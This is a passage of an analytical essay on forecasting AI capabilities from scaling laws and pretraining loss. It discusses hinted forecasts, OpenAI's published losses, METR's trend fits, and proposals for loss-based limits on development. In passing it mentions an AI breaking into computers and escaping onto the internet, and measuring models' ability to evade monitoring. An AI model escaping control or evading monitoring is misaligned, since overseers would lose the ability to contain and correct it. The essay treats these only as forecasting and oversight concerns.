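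Researchers can do this much tuning because small runs take so little compute. If data grow in step with parameters, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But good tuning doesn't make long extrapolations reliable. When the researchers fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, because the estimated floors varied widely. In a comparison of two transformer designs, the predicted winner at very large scale depended on whether the researchers assumed that both had the same floor.

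Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend small experiments for comparing designs, but not for forecasting abilities. If two designs train on the same data and equal loss means equal ability, the design that reaches a given loss with less compute is better, whatever that ability turns out to be. When the data changes, equal loss no longer implies equal ability, so the loss of small models is much less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new dataset will make a model better at mathematics.

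The most recent work tries to make forecasts from models that fail the test altogether. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make each question easier by degrees, by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each word of the answer. With enough help, even weak models score above zero. The researchers fit one S-curve that predicts the score from both scale and amount of help, then set the help to zero to forecast how a larger model will score unaided.

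They tested this on Delphi, a series of open models built for studying scaling. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points. Its actual score was 25.9 per cent. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. On a mathematics contest, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100 per cent for a model in that family that scored 12 per cent. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

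Across all the families and tests in van Adrichem and colleagues' main results, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. Random variation between training runs still mattered, since the average error on Delphi was 3.3 points when they averaged several runs at most levels of compute and 10.2 when they used only the original runs. The method also needs a reliable worked solution to every question, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

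### Which forecasts came before the result

Forecasts made before the large model exists are the strongest evidence, since nobody can choose the tests, the formula or the exclusions afterwards:

| Source | What it predicted | How much more compute than the fitted models | Before the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss on code | At least 10,000 times | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4's average log pass rate on part of HumanEval | At least 1,000 times | Yes |
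| Ruan and colleagues | Scores of 20 new models, from their other scores | Not a forecast from compute | Yes, for the formulas |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model | 1,000 times | No |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attainable scores in the next period | Same range | No |
| Lourie and colleagues | Nothing; they classified 46 existing curves | None | No |

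Loss forecasts have the best record, and extrapolating by a factor of ten thousand is remarkable. The table has only one capability forecast that was based on compute and made before the result, and it covers problems that much smaller models could already sometimes solve. None of the advance forecasts here used compute alone to predict when models would begin to pass a test that every smaller model had failed. The hinted forecasts address that problem directly, but the models they predicted had already been trained.

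OpenAI also disclosed its forecasts only after it knew the results. This doesn't make the forecasts wrong, but it lets a company publish only its successes, and outsiders can't count the failures. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for more capabilities before future training runs, and hoped this would become common.

### Averages over many tasks

Optimists reply that forecasts should target averages over many tasks rather than single tasks. A score on one task depends on its wording, its format and a few hundred questions, and much of this noise should cancel in an average. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Gadre's group found that the logarithm of the average error over many tasks was nearly linear in the loss. In the same experiments, Lourie and colleagues later found only 18 regular tasks out of 46. The two findings are compatible, and together they are the best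 evidence for the optimists' reply. OpenAI saw something similar within HumanEval, where performance on a single problem sometimes got worse with scale while the average improved steadily.

Ruan and colleagues summarised models' benchmark scores with three numbers. The first, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and the three together for about 97 per cent. This is partly unsurprising, because the sample ran from very weak models to strong ones, and strong models are better at most things. Zhang and colleagues found that three such numbers explained about 95 per cent of the variation in their data, but only the first clearly rose with compute. Compute therefore predicts a model's general ability better than its particular strengths.

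Averaging scores across tasks reduces error more when the errors are independent. Suppose the score on each of 46 tasks is typically 10 points off its trend. If the errors are independent, the average is typically off by about 1.5 points. If they have a correlation of 0.3, for instance because the same change in training data affects many tasks, the average is off by about 5.6 points, and adding more tasks hardly reduces that.

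An average over tasks can hide a jump, just as the loss can. If the score on one of the 46 tasks rises by 46 points and the others don't change, the average rises by one point. The average may be enough for a company deciding how much to spend on training, but a safety team worried about one dangerous ability needs a forecast for that ability.

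## Do qualitative jumps follow from scale?

Some researchers doubt that anyone can forecast a particular ability from a loss curve, and see this as a reason to expect sudden changes. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Loss keeps falling as developers scale up their models.
2. Lower loss brings new abilities.
3. A scaling law does not specify which ability comes at which loss.
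4. Therefore, new abilities will arrive in jumps, at times that nobody can predict.

The conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true, because none of them concerns how quickly an ability appears. An ability can start improving at a loss nobody expected and still improve gradually. The premises are still worth testing because they determine what a developer can learn from a loss curve. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 allow a better test than before.

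### The debate over GPT-3

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both research the risks of advanced AI, debated whether AI progress would be gradual. Christiano thought trends were a good guide and offered to predict benchmark scores, revenue and the jobs AI would do. Yudkowsky thought the most important milestones were qualitative and had no known connection to any smooth trend.

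GPT-3 became the test case. One participant had charted perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this number had nothing to do with GPT-3's impact. GPT-3 could do new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, and nobody had predicted the loss at which this would happen. Gwern listed other things that a loss curve could not predict, such as when a model would be able to break into computers and escape onto the internet. Gwern thought the smooth curve was an average of hundreds or thousands of separate S-curves, much like the quanta that Michaud and colleagues proposed two years later.

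Yudkowsky accepted that smooth curves might underlie every sudden event. Someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could use those curves to predict the events, but nobody has made such observations.

Others found it suspicious that the supposedly sudden changes were always hard to measure, and challenged Yudkowsky to name one in advance and bet on it. The challenge was fair because a prediction of unnamed changes is almost impossible to prove wrong. Another participant compared loss to the density of transistors on a chip. Nobody could have used a chart of transistor density to predict when the iPhone would appear, but the straight line was still a good reason to expect further surprising inventions. The comparison supports the second and third premises but not the conclusion, because as microcontrollers became cheaper, they could replace mechanical switches one product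 at a time.

In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, borrowed the title of Anderson's essay for a series of blog posts, *More Is Different for AI*. He expected growing systems to change in kind as well as in degree, but he also argued that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far. One of his examples of a change in kind was uranium, which starts a nuclear chain reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. That jump was predictable, though. Physicists could estimate the critical mass before anyone had assembled one because they had a theory of how neutrons multiply, whereas nobody has a comparable theory connecting loss to abilities.

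In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned the second premise. They pointed out that scaling laws describe perplexity, which hardly matters to users, and that no similar regularity governs new abilities. Larger models had brought new abilities so far, but the next one might not. They added that if models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training text, progress might stop once additional text contains no new tasks.

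The third premise therefore also weakens the argument. If a scaling law doesn't specify which new abilities appear at lower losses, it doesn't guarantee that any will. The reason to expect them has to come from experience with earlier models.

### Whether loss keeps falling

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's base models, meaning the networks after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The aim was to establish loss as a measure that developers could use to compare models and agree on safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short news summary, lists these figures:

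| Loss | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative capabilities, not yet reached |

OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they aren't comparable with Chinchilla's loss of about 1.9 on general text.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted losses by date and fitted two straight lines, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit. METR puts it between about four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet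 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

A forecast from this chart depends heavily on which line one extends. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the faster rate and nearly three years at the slower one.

Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing. It does show that the loss can still fall a long way, but it plots loss against date, and the first premise is about scale. Between one model and the next, a developer can change the architecture, data mixture and training method as well as the size. A scaling law describes how loss changes with scale when those other factors are fixed, so this curve is not a scaling law, even if every model on it followed one.

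In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) gives an ordinary explanation for the break in the trend. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could have applied the accumulated research and used computing power it had not yet exploited. gw treats this as the default explanation unless another proves better, and thinks METR should have included it.

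On this account, the fast rate partly reflects catching up, and extending it for years would be a mistake. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss of 0.91. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from the second half of 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. This rough long-run rate is twice METR's slow rate but less than a third of its fast one.

Anthropic's models somewhat support the idea that OpenAI's earlier difficulties exaggerated the break. Techkoll reports METR's finding that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining before then while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

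### Better algorithms and the unknown floor

Much of the improvement in models comes from better algorithms. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier of capabilities using less than five times Ord's figure for GPT-4's training compute.

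Researchers often combine better algorithms and additional operations into effective compute, which is the number of operations that an unchanged recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. Converting OpenAI's losses into effective compute would require the exponent and the irreducible loss for its code. The next table borrows the exponent of 0.154 from Chinchilla's formula, with compute split optimally, and tries three possible floors:

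| Irreducible loss | Effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Needed to go from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.6 | 73 times | 21 times |
| 0.7 | 3,400 times | No amount is enough |

These figures are only illustrative, because the exponent for OpenAI's code could be quite different. But they show how little we can infer from the published losses about the compute needed for the next improvement. The window that Pachocki describes would be a small step away if the floor were zero, but even its upper edge would be out of reach if the floor were 0.7. As with Chinchilla's constant, a good fit to existing models may not be enough to find the floor.

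The first premise therefore has good support over the range that developers have reached, provided that "scale up" includes better recipes. But the argument also needs the loss to reach the levels at which the new abilities are supposed to appear, and the premise does not specify how far the loss can fall.

### Possible artefacts in the curve

In *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. A small test set is less of a problem for comparing models than for estimating a single model's loss, since every model predicts the same code. But with a small set, the result depends more on what that code happens to contain.

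A more specific version of Ord's worry is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall quickly without a similar improvement on other text. As a partial check, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the perplexity of open-weight base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures were strongly correlated, and switching between them made little difference to the main result. This makes Ord's concern less pressing for open models, but OpenAI's data mixture may have changed more than theirs, and only OpenAI can repeat the test on its own models.

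The tokeniser is another possible problem. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4o used a different one from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser divides the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has a higher loss per token. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would then correspond to 0.859 with the old tokeniser, so a real improvement of about 0.05 over GPT-4 would look like almost none. The early part of the curve would be too flat, exaggerating the contrast with 2026. But a tokeniser change in 2024 could not by itself explain why the loss began to fall faster two years later.

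### Whether lower loss brings new abilities

Kaplan's reply to OpenAI contains the most direct evidence on the second premise. oaoage lists the loss and the score on a capability index, which combines results from many tests, for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
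| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan also lists Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which have about the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

These figures rule out a fixed relationship between loss and ability. They leave open whether lower loss helps, because the models were trained differently after pretraining. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, which it did not do with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss falls by 0.028 and the score rises by 10 points. That fits the second premise, though it compares only two models and their later training was not identical.

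Reinforcement learning can raise a model's benchmark score without lowering its loss, because a reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens during a benchmark, trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. Pachocki has acknowledged that this chain of thought does not reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news.

OpenAI's models show the same separation over time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, discusses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, the best models' ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast. OpenAI's models accounted for this change, while Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both changes,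 with Anthropic adopting it later.

OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its capability scores began rising faster in 2024. Its loss started to fall quickly in early 2026, but according to Techkoll, METR found no matching change in the trend of ECI or of METR's own capability index.

In a note of 5 December 2026, METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, and that OpenAI's models have varied in the balance between this skill and a low base-model loss. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so better use of them could have raised scores while the loss was flat. This explanation is plausible, but two factors could fit almost any pattern in a single index. Testing it would require a separate measure of how much each model gains from additional tokens.

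Ivanov tried to separate the contributions statistically, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted the formula

ECI = constant + a × (loss of the base model) + b × (release date)

after adjusting the loss for differences between tokenisers. The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so the gain at fixed loss was about 52 per cent of the total rate, with an interval from 35 to 75 per cent.

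This supports the second premise only moderately, because the other half of the improvement is associated with lower loss. The release date is a proxy for everything else that changed, including reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the formula which change mattered. Nineteen models is also a small sample, especially since several come from the same developers, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the best closed models.

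This evidence also fits a second premise, that lower pretraining loss usually helps when later training stays the same. The premise doesn't require an entirely new ability to appear at any particular loss. Models may raise their average score on a capability index by doing familiar tasks more reliably.

### Pairing abilities with losses

Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). This repeats the point from 2021 with better data. The pairings of 0.91 with GPT-4 and 0.76 with important mathematics came after OpenAI had built the models.

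Anyone outside OpenAI would have struggled to make such predictions on this particular scale, because the losses are measured on private code. Pachocki calls this code the current main evaluation dataset, which suggests that OpenAI has used others. But forecasters could have made the equivalent prediction with a public text, and there is no sign in the 2021 debate that anyone had done so for GPT-3. Yudkowsky's remark is therefore good evidence for the third premise, that forecasters can't identify the next ability from the scaling law alone.

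Some methods can still predict at least some abilities. OpenAI forecast part of GPT-4's programming performance from much smaller models, and van Adrichem and colleagues later used hints to estimate scores on tests that small models fail. Both methods measure progress on the task itself, so somebody has to think of the task and have a way to score it. That is harder for an ability that nobody has imagined or that developers would prefer not to elicit.

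Pachocki's loss window of 0.68 to 0.70 improves on the earlier pairings because the forecast was made in advance, but it isn't tied to a specific ability. If a model reaches 0.69 and does something impressive, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast succeeded, because models at 0.74 will probably have done impressive things too. A stronger test would list specific tasks, predict the success rate on each at a loss of 0.70, and specify the later training and the computing budget for the attempt.

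The pairing with mathematics is also weak because the model at 0.76 presumably owed some of its results to reinforcement learning and to the tools and time it had for each problem. If a base model with a loss of 0.90 could do as well with the same training, tools and time, 0.76 would not be a threshold. If it could not, the loss mattered, but a model at 0.80 might still do nearly as well. Running the same later training on several base models with different losses would help to show whether there is a threshold, and it would be closer to a scaling experiment than the published chart.

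### How sudden the mathematical results were

Open mathematics problems are a hard test of the view that scale brings nothing new. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, a blog post from August 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes ten major results that OpenAI had just announced. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which answered one of the most important questions in group theory. Another was a proof about how fast certain Ramsey numbers grow. Ramsey numbers measure how large a network must be before a given pattern is unavoidable. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see the Ramsey problem solved in his lifetime.

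Gowers added that language models did not yet seem better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he argued, their speed would already have let them produce a flood of results. Two months later, OpenAI published hundreds of preprints. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, of which OpenAI's model solved 63 per cent completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. About four fifths of the results were general proofs rather than counterexamples.

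The new proofs are a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that models may be limited to tasks represented in their training text, which contained many proofs but not these. The suggestion could still hold if proving theorems counts as a single familiar task and the new results are a large improvement in an old ability. But the limit would then be much less restrictive, since a model within it can still solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

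The results are less clear as evidence of a jump. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of about 9 per cent. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 per cent. The rate may depend on which problems OpenAI chose and how much computation it allowed. The October results each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average, whereas earlier work had used swarms of 10,000 agents.

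A steadily rising success rate can produce sudden news. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has the same chance of solving each of 4,000 problems, and that each generation of models is ten times as likely to succeed as the last:

| Chance of solving each problem | Expected number solved |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 40 |
| 1 in 10 | 400 |

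If the success rate rose tenfold with each generation, the first two generations would probably solve nothing, and the fifth would solve hundreds of problems. Someone who counted solved problems would see a sudden change, despite the constant growth factor. Growth this fast might leave society little time to react, but it would not be a discontinuity, and a test that could measure small success rates would have given some warning.

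Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar point about small test sets in arithmetic. Researchers can generate more arithmetic problems, but they can't create a large supply of major open problems with known answers. They can instead try easier problems that mathematicians have recently solved, as long as the solutions aren't in the training data, and check whether success on those rises first. Judging how abrupt the change in 2026 was would require the success rates of earlier models on the same 4,000 problems, with the same computing budget.

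### Where the inference fails

The argument also needs the premise that a small fall in loss often takes an ability from absent to present. Some of the earlier evidence supports this. In Pythia models, the probability of a correct answer to a simple copying task rose sharply during training. In Du and colleagues' models, exam scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. But those scores then climbed gradually, and many other tests improved from the start. The premise seems true of only some abilities, and we cannot tell from a loss curve whether it will be true of a new one.

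"Cannot be dated" also combines several kinds of uncertainty. To date an ability, one needs to know the loss at which it appears, how quickly the loss will fall and what later training will add. OpenAI's figures show that even the rate at which loss will fall is uncertain. Suppose we knew that an ability appears at a loss of exactly 0.70 in models with current later training. Under METR's two rates, it would still appear either a few months or a few years after a model with a loss of 0.76. If reinforcement learning improved in the meantime, the ability could appear before any base model reached 0.70.

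The most abrupt changes therefore need not come from scale. The 2024 acceleration in capability came with a new kind of training. In gw's account of 2026, OpenAI applied a backlog of research all at once and returned to larger training runs. From outside, both look like jumps in AI progress over time, but neither is a threshold reached by scaling up a fixed training recipe. Even if every ability improves smoothly with scale, a new method can cause a jump that the scaling laws for the old recipe would not predict.

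The evidence still supports a narrower inference, that if loss keeps falling and later training keeps improving, models will probably be able to do things in a few years that current ones can't. Some of those abilities will surprise people. Finding out whether a particular ability appears abruptly requires experiments on that ability.

### Limits set on loss

Pachocki published the losses partly to support a proposal for pacing AI development. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed common limits, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many such schemes.

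Limiting loss has an advantage over limiting compute, because loss also reflects better algorithms. Ord cites a threefold yearly gain from such improvements, and at that rate a fixed limit on training operations would permit 27 times as much effective compute after three years. A limit on loss would not loosen like this, as long as the improvements lowered the loss of the base model.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage summarises:

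- It does not register gains from reinforcement learning.
- Developers can move the number by changing how they train a model or how they format the evaluation.
- It would push development towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

A limit at 0.90 would have allowed both GPT-4o and o3 but prohibited GPT-4.5, which scored lower than o3. If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading companies, a cap on loss would leave progress at about 52 per cent of its previous rate. A year's improvement would then take roughly 23 months, or between 16 and 34 months using the ends of Ivanov's interval. But the estimate comes from a period without a cap. Under a cap, companies would move researchers and computing power into later training, which could make the remaining progress faster than before. Ivanov therefore describes halving the rate of progress as the most that a cap could achieve,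 and adds that even this might be better than doing nothing.

Ivanov also gives an extreme example of the second problem. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to every text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is in other respects. Auditors would notice this, but subtler changes, such as training on less of the kind of text in the test, would be harder to distinguish from ordinary decisions. A secret test set would make gaming more difficult, though companies would have to trust whoever held it. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so they would also need to correct for tokenisers before one limit could apply to all of them. Mowshowitz thinks that comparing successive models within a company is more useful at first than comparing companies.

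These objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone. Pachocki's proposal already includes other measurements, and Kaplan wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also offers to share data with OpenAI and others. They disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about whether to measure it.

The third premise creates a problem that better measurement of loss would not solve. Nobody knows which abilities a model will have at a loss of 0.74 or 0.70, so nobody can set a limit just above the loss at which a dangerous ability appears. Companies could still set a series of limits and pause development at each one for testing. If they tested after every fall of 0.02, the tests would be about seven weeks apart at METR's fast rate and eleven months apart at its slow one. Such tests could catch an ability that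 builds up over several steps while it is still weak. If an ability appears within a single step, the tests would give no warning before a model has it, so the developer would need to contain each new model until testing is complete.
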